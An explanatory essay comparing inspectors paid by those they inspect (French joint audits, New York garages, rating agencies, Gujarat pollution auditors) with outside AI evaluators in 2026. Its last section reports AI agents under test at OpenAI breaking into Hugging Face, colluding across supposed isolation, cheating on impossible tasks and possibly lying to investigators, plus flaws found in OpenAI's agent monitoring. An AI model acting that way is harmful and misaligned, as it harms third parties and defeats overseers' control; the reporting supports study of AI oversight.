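A 2021 model by Biehl, Bleibtreu and Stefani adds the possibility that the two auditors help each other. If they help enough, a joint audit can be both better and cheaper than a single one. Free-riding is most likely when one auditor is much more expert than the other, and then giving the expert more of the work can improve the audit. An even split, which French regulators treat as a safeguard, could therefore make some audits worse. The paper's abstract appears in a submission to the European Commission by Mazars (2022), an accounting firm that campaigned for a second auditor to review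 and co-sign the audits of large listed companies.

### Liability that both auditors share

In the simplified model, auditors free-ride because each bears only part of the losses. If each of two big firms expected to bear the full loss, precision would rise from 10 to 12.6. French law appears to come close to this, because an investor harmed by an error in a joint opinion can claim full compensation from either auditor. But H3C explains that the auditor who pays can recover the other's share, and that insurance covers the claims. An auditor will therefore bear the whole loss only if its partner can't pay, and with insurance it may bear less than half.

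Disciplinary penalties are more likely to keep both auditors working. Each auditor bears its own penalty, and the regulator can punish both for the same failure without halving the penalty for either. An auditor that only skimmed the other's files is itself at fault, whether or not any investor sues.

### Can the client play one auditor off against the other?

A company is opinion shopping when it looks for an auditor who will accept the accounts it wants to publish. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues report that a 2012 draft by Deng and colleagues treated this as a second danger of joint audits. A company with two auditors can shop without replacing either, and the auditors have a reason to please the client because they compete with each other. Lobo et al. call this "internal opinion shopping". The introduction to the published version of Deng and colleagues' paper presents free-riding as the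 drawback of joint audits and doesn't mention opinion shopping.

Whether two auditors are easier to win over than one depends on whether the company must persuade both or only one of them. Suppose each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of giving in on a disputed figure, independently of the other. The company's chance of success is then 4 per cent if it needs both to give in and 36 per cent if it needs only one.

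Although French auditors must publish their disagreements, a company may need to convince only one of them about any given part of its accounts, because only one examines that part in detail and the other may defer to that judgement. H3C says that the auditors adjust the division of work in discussion with the company. The company could use those discussions to have a doubtful subsidiary assigned to the more lenient auditor.

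### What happened to quality and fees

It is hard to observe how well an auditor has done, because accounts can look clean either when there was nothing to find or when the auditor missed something. Many researchers therefore use abnormal accruals as an indirect measure. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash it took in, which can arise, for example, when customers haven't yet paid. Researchers estimate the normal amount for a company of its kind and call the rest abnormal. A large abnormal amount may mean that managers inflated the profit and the auditor let them, or that the company had an unusual year.

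Other studies measure how promptly companies recognise losses, or how often auditors issue a going-concern opinion, which warns that the company may not survive. More frequent warnings could mean that auditors are more willing to issue them or that the companies are financially weaker.

The table compares the results of *Mandated joint audits*, which uses a large sample of European companies, with three sets of results that Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues reviewed.

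| Comparison | Quality with joint audits | Fees with joint audits |
|---|---|---|
| Danish companies with joint and single audits | No difference in abnormal accruals | Higher for auditing, no difference in total |
| French companies and similar German ones | No improvement | Higher |
| Swedish companies that chose joint or single audits | Fewer abnormal accruals, more cautious accounts, better credit ratings | Higher |
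| French companies and others in Europe | Lower audit risk, and going-concern opinions that suggest better audits | Higher |

*Total fees include what companies pay their auditors for other services.*

The Swedish result is the most favourable to joint audits, but the companies chose to have them. A company willing to pay for a second auditor may already have more careful managers. In another study from the same review, voluntary joint audits in Denmark, Finland and Sweden were associated with lower fees, which also suggests that the results depend partly on which companies volunteer.

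Denmark stopped requiring joint audits in 2005, which allows a comparison within one country before and after the change. However, listed companies across the European Union had to adopt international accounting standards that same year, so either change could have caused a difference in accruals. Many Danish second auditors had also been doing little of the work. Losing such an auditor should hardly affect audit quality, so the Danish results are weak evidence about pairs that share the work more evenly.

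Changes in fees support this reading. Holm and Thinggaard's *Leaving a joint audit system* (2014) found that Danish companies saved money by switching to one auditor only if one firm had already dominated the joint audit. The savings were short-lived, and Holm and Thinggaard doubt that they came from lasting gains in efficiency. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues summarised an earlier draft as finding almost the reverse, with the savings going mainly to companies where both auditors had done a substantial share of the work. Denmark has so few listed companies that such a change between drafts isn't surprising.

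Comparisons between countries cover more companies but can't separate the effect of joint audits from other differences between the countries. The CFO's *Joint audits* reports that French companies paid 34.9 per cent more for audits than British ones and 61.3 per cent more than Italian ones, after allowing for differences between the companies and their audits. These figures imply that British companies pay about 20 per cent more than Italian ones, although neither country requires joint audits, so other differences between countries seem to affect fees too. French auditors also serve fixed six-year terms, which could affect both their fees and their independence.

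The International Federation of Accountants' *Joint Audit* reports a smaller gap of 10 to 28 per cent between large French and British companies in 2017, except for the very largest. It concludes that the evidence on joint audits as a whole is unclear.

H3C argues more directly that pairs of auditors discovered reporting problems or fraud at companies including Vivendi Universal and the perfume retailer Marionnaud, and that no major French listed company has gone bankrupt because of fraud. These discoveries are closer to the purpose of an audit than accruals are. But single auditors also discover fraud, and H3C doesn't give a discovery rate for either arrangement. Large frauds that end in bankruptcy are also so rare that a country could avoid them for decades by luck.

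Baldauf and Steckel (2012), in *Joint Audit and Accuracy of the Auditor's Report*, gave auditors a case and decided beforehand which opinion was correct, so they could tell which answers were wrong. Auditors who used a joint approach agreed more often and were more accurate. Only 35 auditors from Austria and Germany took part, and none risked losing a fee.

### Big and small partners

The prediction that a big and a small firm will do worse than two big firms can be tested in France, where every listed company has two auditors, but the results conflict. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, found that companies were least likely to inflate profits through abnormal accruals when both auditors belonged to the Big Four, the largest international accounting networks. Companies with one Big Four auditor were more likely to do so, and companies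 with none were the most likely.

Sophie Marmousez found the opposite in a 2009 conference paper, which Mazars also summarises. Among 177 French companies in 2003, those with two Big Four auditors were slower to recognise losses. Marmousez suggests that two big firms rely on each other more because they have similar methods and equal reputations at stake. Deng and colleagues' model also allows for free-riding between equals, but the cheaper work makes up for it.

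*The Effect of Joint Auditor Pair Composition on Audit Quality* (Lobo, Paugam and colleagues, 2017) looked at write-downs of goodwill. Goodwill is the amount a company pays for another company above the value of its assets, and the buyer should write it down if the purchase goes badly. Among companies whose poor results suggested that a write-down was due, those with one Big Four auditor and one smaller firm were more likely to make one than those with two Big Four auditors, and their write-downs were larger. This measure is closer to a specific decision that an auditor has to challenge than a general measure of accruals is, so it is stronger evidence against the model.

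Companies choose their own pairs of auditors, so none of these comparisons is an experiment. Francis and colleagues found that companies with widely spread ownership were more likely to hire Big Four auditors, so a difference in the accounts may come from the owners rather than the auditors. The model assumes that a small firm adds only more of the same evidence, at a higher cost. If the smaller firm's methods differ enough to reveal what the big one overlooks, the pair could do better despite some free-riding.

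### Paid by the company but hard to shut out

Two guards who shared a boundary in Wolong answered to a government bureau, whereas joint auditors are paid by the company they inspect. French law limits the power this gives the company. Auditors are entitled to see the company's records, so managers can't lawfully hide an awkward contract from one of them. An auditor who objects to the accounts also can't easily be replaced before the six-year term ends, which H3C considers a protection for independence.

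At the end of the term, however, an auditor who wants another six years needs the company's approval. The French accounting firm Eurex's guide *Point sur la nomination d'un commissaire aux comptes* (2021) gives a normal limit of ten years in total, 16 if the company holds a new tender, and 24 if it has joint auditors. Guidance from H2A (2026), the regulator that succeeded H3C, confirms that an auditor can go beyond ten years only after a new tender. A second auditor may make it harder for the first to grow too close to the managers, but the longer limit also gives both auditors more future fees to lose if they offend the managers.

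Joint audits thus resemble the situation of AI evaluators paid by a developer more closely than forests or laboratory games do. One large difference is that the evidence on whether a second auditor helps comes from pairs who were both legally entitled to see the records. Without that right, the company could decide how much each auditor contributed, and an auditor who saw only half the files could not review the other half.

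## Inspectors chosen and paid by those they inspect: New York garages and Gujarat factories

Cars in New York State need regular emissions tests from private garages licensed by the state, and drivers choose and pay the garage. A garage that fails a car therefore risks losing the driver to a competitor at the next test. A French company, by contrast, normally has to wait for a six-year term to end before it can replace a joint auditor it dislikes. Each New York test has one inspector however many garages are nearby, so the number of competing garages can change while the number of monitors stays the same.

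### Garages with close neighbours

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests that 11,423 garages carried out between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not attract drivers by charging less, but they could do so by letting their cars pass.

Most of the money came from later repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and garages typically keep about half of what they charge for repairs as gross profit. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year, a drop of nearly five percentage points given that 42 per cent of all cars came back. If the Jeep's owner has it repaired wherever it is tested, failing it costs the garage about $50 in expected profit over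 the next year, more than the price of the test. The garage might earn some of this back by repairing the fault, but the owner could take the car elsewhere for both the repair and the retest.

To measure competition, Bennett and colleagues counted the other garages within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, of each garage. Garages had 1.6 such competitors on average, and 46 per cent had none. They then compared tests on cars of the same make and model, allowing for mileage, age, year of test and broad postal area. About 93 per cent of cars passed, and the pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher for each additional garage nearby. The first competitor seems to have raised the rate by about three times that amount, and the rate kept rising until the fifth or sixth competitor.

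Bennett and colleagues estimate that if no garage had a close neighbour, cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests, equal to about 2 per cent of all failures. Earlier studies of an older test that is easier to cheat on estimated that inspectors in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed. If cheating was as common in these 28 million tests, close neighbours account for only 2 to 8 per cent of it.

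The true share is probably higher, because a garage with no rival within two blocks may still have a dozen within a mile. But much of the leniency may have little to do with the number of rivals, since even a garage with none nearby would rather keep a customer happy.

### Cheating or coincidence

Garages in crowded areas might pass more cars for innocent reasons, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs that mechanics were erasing records of faults. In the newer test, the garage reads the car's computer, which records faults in the emissions equipment. A mechanic can erase the record by disconnecting the battery, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the car. The indicators are set again only after the car has been driven for a while. A car built between 1996 and 2000 could pass with two indicators unset, but a newer car could have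 only one, so erasing the record was more likely to work on an older car.

| Tests | Change in pass rate per extra garage nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All cars | +0.09 |
| Cars built in 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars built in 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
| Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles | −0.82 |

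*Calculated from the regressions of Bennett and colleagues. The figure for luxury cars could easily be due to chance.*

The whole effect comes from older cars, as expected if garages used this trick to keep customers. But older cars also fail more often, so there are more failures to overturn. Researchers in California found that the stricter limit halved the number of faulty cars that could pass this way, so the limit alone may not explain why the effect disappears.

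The result for luxury cars also suggests that competition was the cause. Their owners were less likely to switch garages when there were others nearby, so a garage risked less business by failing their cars. If garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars only because their mechanics taught each other tricks, luxury cars should have benefited too.

New garages responded most strongly to neighbours. They had few regular customers and could not offer a lower introductory price, and 40 per cent of them stopped testing within a year. They were still not more lenient overall than established garages, although Bennett and colleagues say that newcomers lead a "race to the bottom". A new garage without neighbours passed almost one percentage point fewer cars than an established one, and each neighbour narrowed the gap by only 0.22 points. A new garage would therefore need more than four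 neighbours to be the more lenient of the two, and few had that many.

The last row of the table covers garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the New York City police. These garages can't lose customers, so neighbours should not affect their pass rate. But the rate fell by 0.82 points per neighbour, about nine times the size of the main effect. Bennett and colleagues take this as support for their explanation, because these garages did not become more lenient. The rate may have fallen because driving in crowded areas is harder on cars, in which case the true effect of competition is larger than it looks. Or police cars in busy districts may differ from those elsewhere, which would make them a poor comparison.

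Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open rather than being placed at random. But the different results for older cars, luxury cars and new garages make a coincidence less likely, because another explanation would have to account for all of them.

Having more garages can also weaken inspection even if none of them lowers its standards, because a driver needs only one pass. A company that has to win over only one of its two joint auditors has a similar advantage, but the driver has more inspectors to try. If each garage has a 20 per cent chance of passing a faulty car, independently of the others, a driver willing to try six has a 74 per cent chance of getting a pass.

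### A third rating agency

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, from AAA at the top to D for a borrower in default. Companies that sell bonds usually pay for their own ratings, and a better rating lets them borrow more cheaply. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) describes two competing views. One is that agencies will not sacrifice their reputation by inflating ratings. The other is that competition for paying clients will pressure agencies to inflate them.

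For decades, two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the credit rating market. A third, Fitch, then grew quickly, from fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the first and second halves of 1995 to 2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 per cent in most of the transport industry.

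Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences to examine how the two older agencies, S&P and Moody's, reacted. Where Fitch's share rose, both gave higher ratings, and their ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also predicted default less accurately. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

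Fitch might have grown fastest in industries whose companies were becoming safer or harder to judge. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its share and an industry's profits or demand for debt. Ordinary accounting figures also predicted default at least as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries don't seem to have become harder to judge. To better address similar concerns, the researchers predicted Fitch's later share from its 1995 position alone. These checks make the finding more credible, but an industry could still have changed in a way they didn't measure.

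Fitch's growth also changed the number of monitors, which an extra garage does not. S&P and Moody's rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even if the company doesn't pay them, so a Fitch rating is usually a third opinion. The older agencies may have worked less hard because another agency was also looking, which could explain why their ratings predicted default less well. But careless ratings should be too low about as often as too high, so a wish to please clients more easily explains the general rise in ratings.

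Adding a third agency also made it easier for a company's bonds to count as investment grade, the safer category. Until July 2005, an important bond index classified a bond by the lower of its ratings from Moody's and S&P, so a company needed investment-grade ratings from both. The index then switched to the middle of three ratings, so a company needed any two. If each agency independently has a 20 per cent chance of giving in to the company over a doubtful bond, the company's chance of success rises from 4 to about 10 per cent. Requiring all three agencies to agree would have cut it to below 1 per cent.

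### When a rival improves the ratings

Becker and Milbourn think that competition did harm mainly by making a good reputation less valuable. Suppose the agencies in a market split a profit of 60 a year equally, and value each future year's profit at 90 per cent of the previous year's. An agency that loses its reputation then loses nine times its annual profit, which is 270 if there are two agencies and 180 if there are three. If an agency could earn an extra 200 by inflating ratings before investors noticed, it would stay honest in a market of two but not in a market of three.

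But a reputation is also worth little to an agency without rivals, since its customers have nowhere else to go. The first competitor might therefore improve ratings even if later ones make them worse. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008), which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that previously had only one agency.

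In New York, by contrast, the first neighbouring garage seems to have done the most harm. This is probably because investors want accurate ratings and may stop trusting an agency that inflates them, whereas a driver with a faulty car doesn't want an accurate test. The state wants one but doesn't choose the garage, so a garage gains no customers from a reputation for strictness.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), another study that Becker and Milbourn cite, found that competition among stock analysts had a good effect. Analysts earn their money indirectly from the investors who use their forecasts, and everyone soon learns whether a forecast was right, whereas it may take 10 or 20 years to learn that a bond rating was wrong.

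Results for government ratings are mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, so S&P and Moody's did not simply match a lenient rival. The number of rivals alone can't explain these opposite reactions.

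Thanassoulis (2023) offers one theoretical reason for such differences in *Competition and Misconduct*. In his model, markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to a new competitor by specialising. New York garages had little room to specialise because they all sold the same test at a fixed price.

Who pays seems to matter even when the number of rivals is the same. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. The agencies may have differed in other ways, however. Duflo and colleagues' own work is mainly about an experiment that changed who chose and paid the auditor.

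### How factories bought their audits in Gujarat

Gujarat is a heavily industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure pollutants in the factory's water and smoke.

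The regulator trusted the audit reports so little that it hardly used them, even though the rules looked strict. The regulator had to recertify each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

Audit prices may explain why. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (some $480), but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the experiment, cost about 40,000 rupees. An auditor who did all the work at the average price would have lost about 16,000 rupees. Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, a price at which at least some auditors must have been inventing measurements.

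### Random auditors and unannounced checks

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned 233 factories to it, and the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor Rs 45,000 from a central pool, whatever the auditor reported. Staff from independent engineering colleges then returned unannounced to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks covered a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The colleges were not allowed to audit factories of this kind, so they had no reason to please a future client.

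In the first year, the researchers did not reward or penalize auditors for accuracy, although auditors might have feared being dropped from the scheme. In the second year, the researchers ranked auditors by how closely their readings matched the back-checks. They paid the most accurate half Rs 52,500 per audit, the next quarter Rs 40,000 and the least accurate quarter Rs 35,000, which kept the average at Rs 45,000.

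Back-checking a fifth of visits can test nearly every auditor. If each visit has an independent 20 per cent chance of a back-check, an auditor who makes 15 visits a year to five factories has about a 96 per cent chance of at least one back-check that year. The regulator would have needed many more checks to test every factory than to test every auditor.

### What auditors reported and what factories emitted

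Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made back-checks at factories under the old rules, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Share of readings | Factory chose and paid the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the legal limit, according to the back-check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
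| Just within the limit, according to the auditor | 36.7% | 17.9% |
| Just within the limit, according to the back-check | 9.7% | 9.4% |

*Calculated from the regressions of Duflo and colleagues. "Just within the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of it.*

Under the old rules, about 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. The new rules cut that share by about 80 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings fell in that range under the old rules, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. The new rules reduced the auditors' figure to 39 per cent, still well above the 14 per cent in the back-checks, so some auditors evidently kept inventing readings.

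Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a factory under the new rules than at one that had hired it directly. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings typically vary) lower at factories under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11, although they had reason to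 believe those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. Honest auditing changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on the results. The regulator issued a closure warning or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

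### The same number of auditors, answering to someone else

Under both sets of rules, each factory had one auditor, from the same group of firms that the regulator had already certified. The main change was that factories could no longer reward leniency. A lenient auditor could previously hope for repeat business from the same factory and new business from others, but the new rules assigned auditors by draw and set their fees through the central pool. Dozens of audit firms still existed, but they no longer competed for factories' business.

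The back-checks added a second monitor for a fifth of the readings. In the volunteer's dilemma, a second monitor gives the first a reason to do less. Here, the second monitor's main job was to test the first, so an auditor who left the measuring to the college risked a poor score. During the first year, the regulator received only summaries of the back-checks, without enough detail to punish particular factories, so the auditor's report was still the one that mattered for the factory.

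The arrangement also differs from Ostrom's forests, where guards answered to the people who used the forest. Factories use the air and rivers too, but the people nearby, who suffer most from the pollution, had no say in choosing the auditor under either system. The new rules made auditors answer to the researchers and the regulator on the public's behalf. That works only if those in charge want accurate reports. A regulator that wanted to protect local industry could reward lenient auditors just as factories had.

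### What the trial cannot separate

The new rules introduced random assignment, a higher fixed fee, central payment and back-checks all at once. Duflo and colleagues explain that they had too few factories to test each change separately. The trial therefore can't show whether, for example, random assignment and back-checks would have worked as well at the old, lower fee.

They argue that the parts depend on each other. With a higher fee alone, auditors could take the extra money and go on inventing readings. With back-checks alone, auditors would still gain customers by being lenient. With random assignment alone, a factory could still bribe its auditor, and an auditor paid the old price could not afford to do the work. This is a good argument for introducing the changes together, but the trial did not test any of them alone.

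Only the bonus began later than the other parts, at the start of the second year. The pollution that auditors reported then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at factories under the new rules, compared with the other factories and the earlier trend. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the bonus made auditors more accurate. But that year they also reassigned the factories among auditors and showed auditors how the new formula scored their first year's work. In the Berlin experiments on checking a machine, people worked harder when they merely expected to learn how well they had done, so the scores may have had some effect even without the money.

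The bonus alone was also too small to cover the extra cost of honest work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a factory and testing its samples cost about Rs 26,000 more than not measuring at all, but moving from the lowest payment to the highest earned an auditor only Rs 17,500. An auditor who stopped inventing readings must have had another reason, such as fear of losing future work in the scheme or the certificate.

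It is also unclear how much of the fall in pollution came from more honest reports. Back-checks brought more visitors to the factories, and managers who didn't know that the regulator would see only summaries might have cut pollution because of the visits.

There is some evidence, which Duflo and colleagues call tentative, that back-checks improve accuracy even when the factory pays the auditor. After the colleges began visiting factories under the old rules, auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked became more accurate at those factories too. But the researchers gave priority to checking factories whose auditors also worked under the new rules, and those auditors already knew that a poor match between their readings and the back-checks could reduce their pay. Auditors who had never worked under such a scheme might have ignored a back-check that carried no penalty.

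## Outside evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own outside evaluators and negotiate what those evaluators may see and publish. Nobody assigns auditors to AI developers at random, as researchers did for factories in Gujarat.

Developers had previously brought in outsiders mainly to measure what models could do and to find loopholes in their safeguards. In June 2026, for example, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR online access to the model and answered a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and said at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. A test like this reveals little about how models behave inside the company, which became an urgent question the following month.

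### Six days at OpenAI's offices

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a long task with little supervision. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. On 26 August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

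Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. In the copy of their report that METR published, they add that Greenblatt was contracting with METR. The three used the same records and wrote one report, so it makes sense to count them as one monitor even though they came from two organisations.

They took no payment from OpenAI, which is METR's standard policy. But OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

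OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. One of the seven, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, because the test included many tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. The answer also shifts some of the blame from the model to the test.

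The agreement excluded several matters that an outsider might have considered more important:

- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of incidents
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how badly the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems
- whether OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes were any good

OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. During the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts, so the investigators had seen only about a fifth of them before the last visit.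 They say both return visits greatly improved their understanding and led them to revise and expand the report.

To check whether the records were complete, the evaluators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack. But OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check could not have revealed an agent that was missing from both.

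The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages. These copies made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and tended to accept the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had lied to them. A second team with the same free credits would probably have used the same model and repeated some of its errors.

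### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators had the right to describe the scope and terms of their work. They stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. In one such note, they said OpenAI had cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model involved. The investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI.

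According to Reuters, METR and Redwood stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that worries about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. OpenAI could therefore influence the report without asking for a gentler one. Outsiders cannot tell how much difference this made, and the published findings still embarrassed the company.

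On 9 September, US senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it had restricted the investigators' access to information, and accused it of taking steps to limit independent accountability.

METR and Redwood had a second assignment at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, when each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on company devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the repairs.

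OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to request data from OpenAI's systems instead of looking for it themselves, but they could tell the public about redactions. The researchers who examined the monitoring system saw more of the company's code but could tell the public less. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed list of weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to exploit them. But an evaluator with deeper access does not necessarily give outsiders more information.

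### September's pledges and October's negotiations

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, and a few days later the company said evaluators should have "editorial independence".

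More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter setting out evaluators' own minimum conditions. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

The companies were less generous in the negotiations that followed than in their pledges. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings might expose trade secrets and that evaluators might take ideas to competitors. One person said that by 8 October Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

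Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve their reports while the two sides get to know each other. A new evaluator would therefore start with less freedom than Amodei's phrase suggests.

OpenAI replied that it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. It did this for the Hugging Face report, but not for METR's June evaluation, which OpenAI's staff had to approve, or for the summary of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, whose authors could not disclose redactions. The reply may describe what OpenAI intends to do from now on.

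Reuters also saw an example of the contracts that developers already use with evaluators, which can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry. They matter more here because an evaluator may need to reveal what the developer considers a trade secret, such as how it trained a model, to explain why the model is dangerous.

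To prevent leaks, the companies also discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and banning evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. If the ban applies to whole organisations, it will reduce the number of monitors each developer can have. For example, if six organisations can do this work and two developers want to host all of them, each developer could have six monitors without the ban but only three on average with it. No evaluator could compare the two companies from the inside at the same time either. If the ban applies only to individuals, METR could still send different people to each company, if it had enough staff.

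Anthropic chose Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In September Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. That trust will depend partly on whether Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, whose reports it can approve, or lets it report without approval. It will also depend on Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic. A consulting company that builds its clients' systems on a developer's models, or hopes to, could lose more than the evaluation fee if it writes a harsh report.

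### The four agreements of 16 November

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said their first assessments would focus on alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and on safeguards during training and internal use. It also linked the programme to its commitments under a voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September.

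The evaluators have published some of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review with staff on site.

In the table, reinforcement learning means training in which a model tries things and software rewards the results the developer wants. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

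| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including in ways OpenAI missed? | Are OpenAI's alignment tests after training good enough, and do they cover enough? | What can interpretability reveal about training runs and unwanted behaviour? |
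| Length | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported |
| Access | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and flagged behaviour, for agreed periods | Checkpoints, training and test records and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
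| Contact with staff | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others | Not reported | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Works with OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its findings |
| Payment from OpenAI | Not reported | None, if METR follows its usual policy | Not reported | Not reported |
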